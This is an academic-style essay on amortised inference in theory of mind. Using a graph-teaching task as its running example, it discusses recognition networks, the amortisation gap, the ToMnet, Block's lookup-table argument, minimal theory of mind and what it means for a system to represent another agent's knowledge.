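A third possibility is to train a recognition network, which maps the evidence directly to a posterior. For the graph task, it would take the graph, the rewards and the learner's path as input and output a probability for each state of knowledge. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes this kind of amortisation as learning fast pattern recognition that approximates the outcome of slow deliberation. Unlike a table of stored answers, such a network can also give sensible answers for cases that were not in its training data.

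### Training a network to give posteriors

It may seem that somebody would have to calculate a great many posteriors to train such a network. In fact nobody has to calculate any. The trainer draws a state of knowledge $K$ from the prior, lets a simulated learner with that knowledge choose a path $\zeta$, and shows the network the path. The trainer then adjusts the network's settings $\phi$ to raise the log of the probability it gave to the true $K$. Over many simulated learners, this amounts to

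$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{p(K,\zeta)}\big[\log q_\phi(K \mid \zeta)\big]$$

where $q_\phi(K \mid \zeta)$ is the network's answer. On the small graph, three states of knowledge lead to the path S-A-C, and a simulated learner who takes that path is equally likely to be in any of them. The network can't tell which, so it gets the best average score by giving each a probability of 1/3. Bayes' rule gave the same answer.

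The same holds for any problem, because the average score for a given path splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(K \mid \zeta)}\big[\log q_\phi(K \mid \zeta)\big] = -H\big[p(K \mid \zeta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(K \mid \zeta)\,\|\,q_\phi(K \mid \zeta)\big)$$

$H$ is the uncertainty that remains once the path is known, and it does not depend on the network's parameters. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's answer is from the true posterior, and is zero only if they are identical. Raising the score therefore moves the network's answer towards the posterior. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) write their training objective directly as the average of this divergence in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*.

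In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) make the equivalent argument for networks that predict the next observation, and trace it to a theorem Aitchison proved in 1975. They conclude that a trained network can capture any behaviour a Bayesian model can. If they are right, a good fit between the Bayes Optimal Teacher and someone's choices cannot by itself count against amortisation.

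The argument holds only if the network is flexible enough to express the posterior and training finds the best settings. The second condition is less certain. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees it, although they report that networks trained this way often come close to exact inference in practice.

They also point out that training needs only samples, without an explicit prior or likelihood. So a teacher who had met thousands of learners, and found out afterwards what each had known, could learn the mapping without any theory of how learners plan. The teacher would reach the same answers as inverse planning without using it.

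### The amortisation gap

A recognition network uses the same settings for every case, and the resulting error is called the amortisation gap. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured it in networks that describe images by a small number of hidden variables. For each image $x$, the recognition network gives an approximate posterior $q$ over those variables. The score of $q$, written $\mathcal{L}[q]$, is at most $\log p(x)$ and equals it only if $q$ is the exact posterior. The difference between $\log p(x)$ and $\mathcal{L}[q]$ has two parts.

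Let $q^*$ be the best posterior of the permitted form, fitted to that one image. The approximation gap, $\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]$, arises because the permitted form is too simple. A single bell curve, for example, can't match a posterior with two peaks. The amortisation gap, $\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]$, arises because the network uses one mapping for all images instead of fitting each one separately.

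| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Items of clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Small colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

These figures are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and come from networks with simple bell-curve posteriors. Amortisation caused most of the error for the harder images. A larger recognition network reduced the amortisation gap to 1.11 for digits and 3.09 for clothing, so the gap depends partly on the network's capacity.

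The small graph shows where such errors fall. Suppose that E is worth 1 rather than 5. The learner would then choose S-A-C over S-B-E anyway, so the path reveals nothing about S-B, and the probability that the learner knows S-B stays at 1/2. With E at 5, it is 1/3. Now imagine a network too small to take the reward at E into account. Nine in ten of its training cases with this path have E at 5, and one in ten has E at 1. The best single answer it can learn is

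$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.35$$

This estimate is off by less than 0.02 in the common case but by 0.15 in the rare one, even though the network makes the best use of the information it can take in.

A system can narrow the gap by doing some of the inference online. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) trained networks that improve their first estimate over repeated steps and outperformed standard recognition networks on several image and text datasets. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) treats amortised and iterative inference as two ends of a continuum. According to *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, slower, iterative inference should help most when the situation is new, the input is ambiguous, or accuracy matters more than time and energy.

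How much a system can amortise also depends on how much its problems have in common. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) contrasts recognising objects in ordinary light, where the same computations keep recurring, with solving arbitrary problems, where far fewer do. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026), which presents one network that can fit several families of psychological models, warns that covering many inference problems may reduce statistical accuracy. A teacher who sees the same six-node graph every day could therefore amortise nearly everything, while one who gets a new graph on each trial would need a mapping that works across graphs.

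### Do people reuse their inferences?

Gershman and Goodman tested whether people store parts of an inference and combine them. They showed participants a military hierarchy with a general at the top, two officers below, and junior officers below those. An enemy was trying to bribe them. The general had a 0.5 probability of defecting. Everyone else had a 0.7 probability of defecting if their superior had defected and 0.3 if their superior was loyal. Participants learned what some of the officers had done and guessed whether another had defected.

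Two of the six questions mattered most. The sub-question asked about a middle officer, $M$, given what two juniors, $X$ and $Y$, had done. The target question asked about the general, $L$, given the same two juniors and the other middle officer, $Z$. Probability theory links them:

$$P(L \mid X,Y,Z) = \sum_M \frac{P(L \mid M,Z)\,P(M \mid X,Y)\,P(Z \mid M)}{P(Z \mid X,Y)}$$

The calculation for the target question includes the answer to the sub-question, $P(M \mid X,Y)$, so someone who reuses that answer will carry over any error in it. If $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have all defected, the correct answers are 0.84 for the middle officer and 0.80 for the general. A person who says 0.70 for the middle officer and reuses that figure should say 0.76 for the general.

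In the first experiment, 146 people guessed whether the officer had defected and rated their confidence, which Gershman and Goodman converted into a probability. Half saw the sub-question before the target and half saw it afterwards. Across both groups, the average answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct posteriors, so in aggregate, people looked like competent Bayesians.

The pattern of individual errors differed between the two question orders. Gershman and Goodman put each person's answer to the sub-question into the formula and compared the result with that person's answer to the target. The correlation was 0.28 when the sub-question came first and −0.11, not significantly different from zero, when it came later. With 73 people in each group, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

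People who are confident about everything might produce such a correlation without reusing anything. To check, Gershman and Goodman applied the same formula to a control question that had the same structure as the target but no sub-question among the other five. They found no correlation in either order. The control and the target came at the same points in both orders, so practice can't explain the difference.

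In the second experiment, 134 people answered the same questions by pressing a key as fast as they could. The researchers analysed only the 103 who gave the more probable answer to the target. These people answered the target faster than the control question if they had already seen the sub-question, but not significantly faster if they hadn't.

This is good evidence that people don't treat related questions as unrelated problems, but the effect is modest, since a correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the answers. The experiment also doesn't show how people answered the sub-question in the first place. Gershman and Goodman reproduced the pattern by simulating a reasoner who draws random samples and stores the resulting estimates, but they say other methods could produce it too. They also acknowledge that someone who sees the target question first might answer the sub-question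 along the way and reuse that answer later. They suspect that question order affects how people break up the problem, but leave this open.

In 2018, Dasgupta and colleagues extended the idea to how people generate hypotheses. For example, a teacher who had already thought of "she knows S-B but not B-E" for one learner might consider it sooner for the next. *Memory as a Computational Resource* (Dasgupta and Gershman, 2021) reviews behavioural and neural evidence that people reuse past computations.

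### Learning to infer with limited capacity

A 2020 paper by Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman is closer to the idea of a recognition network. They trained a neural network on many probability problems and varied its number of hidden units, the elements between input and output. According to Binz and colleagues' 2023 review, a network with only one hidden unit reproduced many human biases, including conservatism (revising beliefs too little after new evidence) and base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to the prior).

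It is surprising that one system sometimes neglects the prior and sometimes neglects the evidence, because these errors have opposite effects. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) explains the theory's reasoning, which is that a mapping with limited capacity has to concentrate on the kinds of problem that come up often. Whether it neglects the prior or the evidence can then depend on which was usually more useful for those problems.

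A teacher who has only taught learners who know half of the edges, for instance, has had no reason to learn how advice should vary with the prior. Told that a new class knows only a quarter of the edges, this teacher might still respond to S-A-C, with E at 10, by revealing B-E. That would neglect the base rate, because B-E now has an expected gain of 1.6, compared with 2 for A-D. A teacher who had worked mostly with graphs on which the path revealed little about what the learner knew would have learned to rely on the prior, and would react too little to an unusually informative path.

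The theory could also explain why a problem's subject matter affects people's answers. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* cites a 2017 experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which people inferred medical conditions from the results of diagnostic tests. The participants' judgements depended on what the probabilities were about as well as on the probabilities themselves, whereas someone who applied Bayes' rule mechanically would respond only to the probabilities. A reasoner who had learned to infer from familiar cases could well be influenced by the subject matter.

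### Signatures of amortised inference

Amortised inference can leave traces in the order, speed and errors of a series of answers, even if each answer alone looks Bayesian.

| What varies | Exact online inference | Amortised inference | Fixed heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A related question came earlier | No effect | Can speed up the answer and pass on errors | No effect |
| Number of possible states of knowledge | More states take longer | Little effect once trained | Little effect |
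| How often similar questions came up before | No effect on accuracy | Rare kinds of question get worse answers | No effect on accuracy |

Order effects should appear when a system stores answers, or parts of answers, while answering a series of questions. A recognition network with fixed parameters and no record of earlier questions should not show them. Its errors should instead reflect the mix of cases it was trained on.

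Speed separates amortised from exact online inference better than it separates amortised inference from heuristics. The 17-edge graph in the task instructions allows about 4,000 times as many states of knowledge as the small graph. A teacher who advised equally quickly on both would almost certainly not be going through every state, but might be using either a trained mapping or the path rule. (An online reasoner who draws a fixed number of samples could also be equally quick on both.)

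The errors are hard to interpret because experience should affect a good Bayesian too. A teacher who has met many knowledgeable learners should expect the next one to know a lot. But if answers depend on how common the question was even when the prior is held fixed, that suggests amortisation. In the example with E at 1 and at 5, the prior was 1/2 for every edge in both cases. An online reasoner would answer both correctly, but the small network's answer to the rare case was shifted towards the answer to the common one.

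All of these signatures can be missing even when inference is amortised. A network with ample capacity and thorough training may have no measurable gap on familiar kinds of problem, and a person who has forgotten the earlier answer can't reuse it. The absence of errors is therefore weak evidence for online inference.

### The ToMnet

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) applied amortised inference to other minds. They built a neural network, the ToMnet, that predicts what simulated agents will do next from how they have moved around a grid. They chose amortised inference because an observer has to keep up with events, and Bayesian methods like those of Baker and colleagues were slow. They also wanted the network to learn how agents behave without a built-in model of rational planning.

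The ToMnet has three parts. A character network reads the agent's past episodes, $\tau_1, \tau_2, \ldots$, and condenses them into a list of numbers, the character embedding. A mental-state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, $\tau_{\text{now}}$, and combines it with the character embedding to give a mental-state embedding:

$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f_\theta(\tau_j), \qquad e_{\text{mental}} = g_\phi(\tau_{\text{now}},\, e_{\text{char}})$$

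A prediction network then uses both embeddings and the current state of the grid to predict, for example, the agent's next move and the object it will pick up. The trained weights hold what agents have in common, while the embeddings describe one agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and the embeddings to a posterior.

"Machine Theory of Mind" first compared the ToMnet with exact Bayesian inference, using agents that each chose among five actions at random with their own fixed probabilities. In one population, most agents nearly always repeated the same action. After seeing one of these agents move left once, a Bayesian who knew the population would give a 96% probability to its moving left again. In another population, whose agents' choices were much more mixed, that probability was 25%. The ToMnet's predictions were close to the exact ones. It did worse when tested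 on a different population from the one it had trained on, as a Bayesian with the wrong prior would.

The most ambitious experiment was a version of the Sally-Anne test. In the original test, a child watches someone put an object away and leave, then sees the object moved. The child passes by recognising that the person still believes the object is in its old place. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object but had to step on a marked square elsewhere before going to it. When the agent stepped on the square, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it, so it noticed nearby swaps but missed distant ones. When it missed a swap, it headed back to the object's old location.

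The ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including the swaps, but it still predicted that agents would change course after a nearby swap and mostly carry on after a distant one, although it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. The pattern was much the same when its training data contained no swaps.

Rabinowitz and colleagues mixed agents with different fields of view, so the ToMnet could not predict all of them accurately by assuming that agents respond to anything within one fixed distance. It had to infer from past behaviour how far each agent could see, and its predictions differed between agents in the right direction. The ToMnet therefore probably did not rely on a fixed distance rule, but it might still have combined an estimate of each agent's range with a rule about nearby changes, without tracking where the agent thought each object was.

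The original ToMnet could predict behaviour but could not report beliefs. To change this, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to state where they thought each object was, and then trained a ToMnet to predict those statements from the agents' behaviour. It learned to predict false beliefs as well as true ones. But this method requires access during training to what other agents believe, which is rarely available outside a simulation. It also covers only the beliefs someone has chosen to ask about. And the agents' statements did not guide their actions, because a separate output produced the statements from the same internal state that produced the actions.

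How much the researchers could learn about an agent from its embedding depended on how they built the network. In a simple task, a two-number character embedding sorted agents by their favourite object, although nobody had trained the network to name one. With more complex agents, the embedding needed eight numbers, and the researchers could find little structure in it. When they added a penalty on how much information the embedding could hold, it separated agents by type and by favourite object. It also split one type into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

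The ToMnet amortises inference but still has an internal state that describes the particular agent it observes. Evidence that a teacher's advice comes from a learned mapping therefore would not rule out that the teacher also represents what the learner knows.

### After the ToMnet

Later researchers reused the ToMnet's design or changed what its internal states represent. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses the same three modules to model teammates. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) instead trains a network on labelled intentions, such as picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked.

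Jha and colleagues combined a recognition network with explicit planning. In their main example, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks side by side, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her. Bob doesn't know which blocks she wants, so an observer trying to infer Bob's aim also has to infer what Bob thinks Alice is doing. With 45 pairs of blocks and two possible aims for Bob, there are 90 hypotheses. The network proposes a few goals for Alice, and a planning model evaluates how well each explains both agents' actions.

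With six samples, this method was about as accurate as exact inference over all 90 hypotheses. The network that guessed Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time, so it was useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. A ToMnet trained on the same task did poorly, which suggests that amortising all of the inference can fail on nested reasoning where amortising only the choice of hypotheses works. However, the comparison covers just one way of training a ToMnet.

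Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *HiVAE*, gave their network three layers named after beliefs, desires and intentions. It predicted where simulated pedestrians were heading on a campus map with 3,185 points. After a quarter of the route, its Brier score (where 0 is perfect) was 0.10, against 0.86 for a ToMnet and 0.96 for a Bayesian model. But its score was still 0.10 after 95% of the route, so the additional observations seem to have hardly improved its predictions. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ties the three layers to the mental states they are named after.

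Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that connection in a follow-up, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. Each simulated pedestrian prefers some of 24 places to others and may wrongly believe that a few of them are closed. The network learns from the true preferences and beliefs during training, and afterwards has to infer them from the pedestrian's routes. It predicts the destination using only these inferences and the current route, so a researcher can edit an inferred belief and see how the prediction changes.

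| Share of the route seen | Structured network | Bayesian inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.3% correct | 34.8% correct |
| 100% | 55.6% correct | 93.1% correct |

The Bayesian model had the advantage of knowing that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, which matters most towards the end.

Replacing the network's inferred preferences with those of someone who wanted a different kind of place raised the predicted probability of that kind by 13 to 34 percentage points on average, depending on the pedestrians and on how the substitute was constructed. The network did much worse with beliefs. Its F1 score for identifying places that a pedestrian wrongly thought closed was 33% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect). Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones,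 and the effect for familiar pedestrians became statistically borderline once the analysis allowed for repeated walks by the same individuals. A version of the network with no belief component predicted destinations within one percentage point of the full version. The structured network therefore has an internal state for what the pedestrian believes, but its predictions barely depend on it.

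## What counts as explicitly representing another agent's knowledge

The pedestrian network barely used its own inferences about beliefs, so to say that a system "represents" another agent's knowledge can mean several things. In the graph task, four claims about a teacher are easy to run together:

| Claim | Meaning for a teacher |
|---|---|
| Bayesian choice | It reveals an edge that the Bayes Optimal Teacher would rate best |
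| Information | Its internal state varies with what the learner knows |
| Use | That information affects which edge it reveals |
| Search | When it chooses, it works through hypotheses about what the learner knows |

Each claim can be true while the one below it is false. Suppose the reward at E on the small graph is 3. After the path S-A-C, the best edge to reveal is A-D. A learner who takes S-B-E earns 3 and could improve only by taking S-A-D, which is worth 4. This learner must be unaware of S-A, A-D or both, and with a prior of 1/2 for each edge, revealing either one has an expected gain of 1/3. A learner who takes S-A-D already has the best path, so no advice helps. A teacher who always reveals A-D therefore does as well as the Bayes Optimal Teacher on every path, without observing the learner. Its choices are Bayesian even though nothing inside it carries information about what the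 learner knows.

Someone who follows the reward heuristic may well watch the learner's path and remember it. This memory contains information about which edges the learner lacks, but it does not affect the advice.

A system can also use such information without searching. A recognition network can turn the path into a probability that the learner knows each edge, and a simple rule can then pick the advice from those probabilities. The network doesn't search through hypotheses at decision time, because training has already fixed the mapping from paths to probabilities. So describing a system as amortised, as the ToMnet is, rules out only that it searches.

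Searching over hypotheses also doesn't guarantee a Bayesian choice. The teacher who imagined random learners and compared only their first step did search over hypotheses, but when E was 6 it gave advice that was wrong by the exact calculation.

### A table with 17 rows

The example graph from the task instructions of Harootonian and colleagues shows how little machinery Bayesian choice can require. Node 0 is at the top, with three rows of three nodes below it, numbered from left to right. Node 4 leads to two end nodes, node 5 to three and node 6 to two. A learner who sets off through node 1 can go on to node 4 or 5, which gives five complete paths. There are seven through node 2 and five through node 3, so 17 in all. (It is a coincidence that there are also 17 edges.)

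The edges allow 131,072 states of knowledge, but the teacher sees only which of the 17 paths the learner took. If the graph, the rewards and the prior stay the same, the Bayes Optimal Teacher's advice depends only on that path, so a table with one row per path reproduces the advice exactly. Filling in the table takes 17 calculations, but after that the teacher only has to look up the path.

In the example from the instructions, the learner walks 0-1-5-8 and earns 4. It must know those three edges but not 5-7, which would have earned it 6. It also can't know both 1-4 and 4-7, which together would have earned it 5. This leaves 6,144 possible states of knowledge. In all of them, revealing 5-7 raises the score to 6, the highest in the graph, so 5-7 is the right entry for the row whatever the prior. With a prior of 1/2 for each edge, 5-7 is also the right entry for the other five paths that go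 through node 5 and end at node 8 or 9.

Someone who saw only the advice could not tell whether it came from this table or from a teacher who had worked through all 131,072 states. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) likewise observes that neural networks can carry out a task perfectly in different internal ways that cannot be told apart by their performance on it.

### What a compact solution has to compute

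The table works for only one set of rewards. In the examples in the instructions, the start node is worth 0 and every other node is worth a whole number from 0 to 3. If each of the nine other nodes can take any of those four values, there are $4^9$, or 262,144, sets of rewards. If any of the 17 edges can also be missing, each path exists in $2^{14}$, or 16,384, graphs.

| What can vary | Rows in the table |
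|---|---|
| Path | 17 |
| Path and rewards | 4,456,448 |
| Path, rewards and edges | About 73 billion |

The table grows unwieldy because the teacher has to give advice in a wide variety of situations, not because there are many states of knowledge. Adding another row of three nodes would multiply the number of states by 128, but for fixed rewards the table would grow only from 17 rows to 41.

A compact program would have to calculate its answers instead of storing them. Part of the calculation is easy. Every state of knowledge that survives the evidence is one in which the learner's path $\zeta$ was the best available, so the learner's current score is simply the value of that path, $v(\zeta)$. Revealing an edge $x$ helps only if it completes a better path whose other edges the learner already knows. The expected gain is therefore

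$$U(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{p}\,\big(v(p) - v(\zeta)\big) \;\Big|\; \zeta\Big]$$

where $p$ ranges over the better paths that contain $x$ and that the learner could complete with $x$ alone, and the gain counts as zero if there are none. The program has to find the paths that beat the one the learner took and estimate how likely it is that the learner lacks only one edge of each. It could also compute something else that always ranks the edges in the same order.

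Either way, choosing the advice requires much less information than the full posterior contains. The posterior assigns a probability to each of 131,072 states, whereas the advice is a choice among 17 edges, which takes just over four bits to record. On the small graph with E at 5, A-D stays the best advice unless the teacher is more than two-thirds sure that the learner knows S-B but not B-E, or the reverse. Because a wide range of posteriors leads to the same choice, even a perfect record of good advice is weak evidence of how finely a teacher distinguishes between states of knowledge.

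### Information, use and error

Philosophers have proposed conditions for when an internal state represents something rather than merely correlating with it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023. The system's internal activity must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activity to misrepresent the property.

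Carrying information is a weak requirement. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, though no cognitive system is involved. On this view, even a state that correlates strongly with a fact represents that fact only if the state plays a role in the system's processing that depends on the state's content.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish whether a system contains information from whether that information is relevant to the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later processing can exploit, and whether the system uses it. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but only further processing makes the object's identity "explicit", by which they mean that a simple linear readout can recover it. Even then, the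 system might not use it.

In 2017, developers trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that a single neuron predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best methods of the time. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, treat this neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind. But they note that a later paper questioned the neuron's role in the network's predictions, with unclear results.

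Li and colleagues also count a model as learned only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. A teacher in the graph task receives the learner's path, so it would not count if the teacher's internal state encoded that the learner knows the edges it walked. Encoding whether the learner knows the edge A-D would be stronger evidence, because this depends on both the path and the rewards. If the learner takes the path S-A-C, we can infer that it doesn't know A-D if D is worth more than C, but not if C is worth more.

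Whether misrepresentation belongs on the list is disputed. Baker, Lange and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. Misrepresentation can explain the error but a lack of information can't, since this person's visual system carries as much information about the object's location as anyone else's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. If a network that judges whether things are the same gives a wrong answer, it may be because part of the network misrepresents two different inputs as the same. *Representation in large language models* leaves the condition out. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still bring reliable success on a particular task, so accuracy and inaccuracy alone explain nothing.

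The condition does capture a real difference between teachers. Suppose a learner knows A-D but carelessly walks to C. One teacher wrongly infers that the learner doesn't know A-D and gives unhelpful advice. Another gives the same advice just by following a rule about unused edges, without holding any belief about the learner that could be wrong.

### A working definition

One useful definition for this dispute is that a system explicitly represents what another agent knows if it has an internal state that varies with that knowledge, uses the state in choosing, and uses the same state for more than one task. This definition excludes mere correlations without ruling out amortised systems from the start. Its sense of "explicit" differs from the one in *Use and usability* because it concerns what the state does, not how easily an outsider can read it.

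Requiring more than one task goes beyond Harding's conditions, but it fits how people usually think of theory of mind. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines machine theory of mind as learning to map agents to models of them. Each model must be able to produce a range of outputs, such as the agent's intention, its likely next decision and its emotional state, and Cuzzolin makes no assumption about their mathematical form. A teacher who represented a learner's knowledge could, for instance, also name the edges the learner probably doesn't know, or predict its route if the rewards changed.

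The definition does not mention search or error, but it allows errors to be identified. For example, a teacher who wrongly concludes that the learner lacks A-D will give poor advice and will also wrongly predict that the learner would avoid A-D next time. If the same state causes both mistakes, there is good reason to say that it misrepresents the learner's knowledge.

### Block's machine

The lookup table is the simplest hard case. Learners with different knowledge tend to take different paths, so the selected row varies with what the learner knows, and that row determines the advice. The table therefore meets the first two parts of the definition, but not the last, because it can only recommend an edge.

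But someone could easily add columns to the table, one listing the edges the learner probably lacks and another giving its predicted next route. The row number would then serve three tasks. To exclude this, "more than one task" has to mean that the state helps with tasks for which nobody has stored the answers. The extended table doesn't show how the learner would respond to new rewards until its author works that out and adds another column.

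Block makes a similar argument about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagines a machine built to hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible. Each time the questioner types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

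Block's argument rules out only certain ways of producing the behaviour, so processing doesn't have to be humanlike to count. It would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved just as people do but their minds worked quite differently. Similarly, Li and colleagues say that a program could predict the board in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up sequences of moves, but that it would be unhelpful to say it had a model of the game.

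One objection is that nobody could build the machine. By one rough estimate that Block considers, an hour's conversation would require about $10^{1500}$ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a claim about what intelligence is has to hold in every conceivable case, including impractical ones. He adds that redefining intelligence as responding sensibly without an exponential explosion of search would concede his argument, because it adds a condition on internal processing.

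The objection doesn't apply to the graph task, because the table would fit on an ordinary laptop. Each of its 73 billion rows needs five bits to pick out one of 17 edges, so the table would take up about 46 gigabytes. It would match the Bayes Optimal Teacher on every graph that this ten-node layout allows, with every set of whole-number rewards from 0 to 3.

### Worth revealing or unknown?

A network might have an internal state for how much the learner would gain from each edge, but none for how likely the learner is to know that edge. This state varies with the learner's knowledge and drives the choice, so it is harder to dismiss than a row number.

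Changing the rewards can change the expected gain from revealing an edge without changing the probability that the learner lacks it. After the path S-A-C on the small graph, raising the reward at E from 5 to 10 increases the expected gain from revealing B-E from 1 to 8/3, but the probability that the learner lacks B-E stays at 2/3. On the larger graph, revealing 5-9 to the learner who walked 0-1-5-8 gains nothing whether or not the learner knows that edge, because node 9 is worth nothing. The network's state would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't be used to work out whether the learner knew 5-9.

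By the working definition, this network represents the value of advice, not what the learner knows, though it might still be an excellent teacher. It amortises the inference and the decision together, whereas a network that outputs a posterior amortises only the inference, and other tasks can use that posterior. Only edges that the learner may lack can be worth revealing, so a classifier trained to detect "unknown" edges from the network's activity would probably do better than chance. That result could mislead a researcher into thinking that the network represents the learner's knowledge.

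### What others have seen and what they believe

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, ask what someone could represent that would let them keep track of other people's beliefs without representing beliefs as such. They draw an analogy with food poisoning, where a person with no concept of toxins can still avoid many of them by treating foul-smelling food as dangerous. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether belief also has "something like an odour".

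Their proposal uses two simple relations, encountering and registering. An agent encounters an object if the object is near enough, well enough lit and not hidden behind a barrier. An agent registers an object at the place where the agent most recently encountered it. An observer with a minimal theory of mind assumes that agents can act successfully on an object only if they register it in the right place, and that agents who register it in the wrong place act as if it were there.

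Tracking where an agent last encountered an object is enough to pass some tests of false belief. In a 2005 experiment, 15-month-old infants watched as an adult saw a piece of melon go into one box. The melon then moved to another box while the adult was away. The infants' looking times suggested that they expected the adult to reach into the first box. An infant who tracked only where the adult had last encountered the melon would have had the same expectation.

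Minimal theory of mind fails when someone is mistaken about identity. If Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore, and Charly is Samantha, it doesn't follow that Mitch believes Samantha is in Baltimore. But registration is a relation to the person, however Mitch thinks of her, so if he registers Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there. An observer who relied on registration could not explain why Mitch keeps searching for Samantha.

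The graph task never tests this limit, because a learner knows some of the true edges and doesn't know the others, but never believes in an edge that doesn't exist. A teacher with a minimal theory of mind could see a learner walk S-A-C and infer that it had registered those edges. To infer that the learner doesn't know A-D, the teacher would also have to understand that the learner would have preferred the larger reward. Butterfill and Apperly allow minimal theory of mind to be extended with a simple stand-in for desire.

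Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) argue in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources* that tracking knowledge alone may be the best strategy for an observer with limited resources. An observer who already has a map of the world can mark which parts of it another agent shares, without drawing a second map of that agent's beliefs. A teacher with the 17-edge graph would need 17 marks, or 17 probabilities if the teacher is unsure.

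In Quillien and Taylor-Davies's simulations, an actor may or may not see an item go into one of three boxes, and the item is sometimes moved afterwards without the actor's knowledge. An observer who knows where the item is predicts which box the actor will choose. Quillien and Taylor-Davies calculated the best policy for observers who could take in different amounts of further information. When unseen moves were rare, observers with little capacity recorded whether the actor knew the item's location, but not which box the actor had in mind. They predicted the choices of knowledgeable and ignorant actors well, but failed to predict those of actors with false beliefs. They also failed when the item left its box and came back. The actor's belief was then true by luck, but these observers treated the actor as ignorant and did worse than an observer who took in no further information.

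The saving depended on observers already having the map. The strategy did not emerge when the resources used to track the item were counted as well. Quillien and Taylor-Davies assume that evolution, development or learning has approximately solved this optimisation problem, and that the observer just carries out the resulting policy. The internal states that emerged were also useful for a second task, working out the state of the world from an actor's behaviour. So these observers meet the working definition for knowledge, though not for belief, and they do so without searching for a policy.

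The definition requires less than some philosophers would. Butterfill and Apperly point out that registration lacks belief's links to reasons and to other mental states. A teacher can mark edges as "registered" without having a concept of knowledge. The weaker standard seems to be the relevant one for predicting and helping a learner who can be ignorant but not mistaken.

### Marr's levels

The computational level is the most abstract of Marr's three levels of explanation and concerns what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level specifies how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that turn one into the other. For example, two cash registers can both add correctly while one uses decimal digits and the other binary. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the algorithm's steps.

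Bayesian choice is a claim at the computational level. The claims about information, use and search concern the algorithmic level, so a theory can be right about Bayesian choice and leave them open. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) deliberately leave these claims open. They set out how an observer should infer someone's beliefs from what that person has been exposed to, in what order and from whom. If Sam sees a bag labelled "chocolate", she will believe it contains chocolate unless a friend she trusts has told her it contains popcorn. Gurney and Marsella specify the inputs and outputs of this inference without committing to an algorithm or a brain mechanism.

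Butterfill and Apperly also present their theory as computational, which is why experiments on identity could test it. Minimal and full theories of mind yield different answers about Mitch and Samantha, so they compute different functions. The 17-row table and the Bayes Optimal Teacher compute the same function on their one graph and differ only at the algorithmic level, so no choice on that graph could distinguish them.

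### Is good enough behaviour all there is?

Some philosophers would reply that this difference doesn't matter. In a 1976 passage that Block quotes, Michael Dummett says a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language would have as good a claim as a person to implicit knowledge of how the language works, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Gurney and Marsella cite Daniel Dennett's related idea of the intentional stance, on which attributing a belief is a practical act of interpretation. On this view, if the best way to predict a teacher's advice is to treat the teacher as tracking what the learner knows, then the teacher has a theory of mind in the only sense the term has.

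There are good reasons for this reply. People credit one another with a theory of mind every day without examining anyone's brain. The reply can also rule out the 17-row table from its behaviour alone, because the table's advice is wrong as soon as the rewards change. Good enough behaviour has to mean good behaviour across a wide range of situations, and the wider the range, the more it excludes imitations that take little computation.

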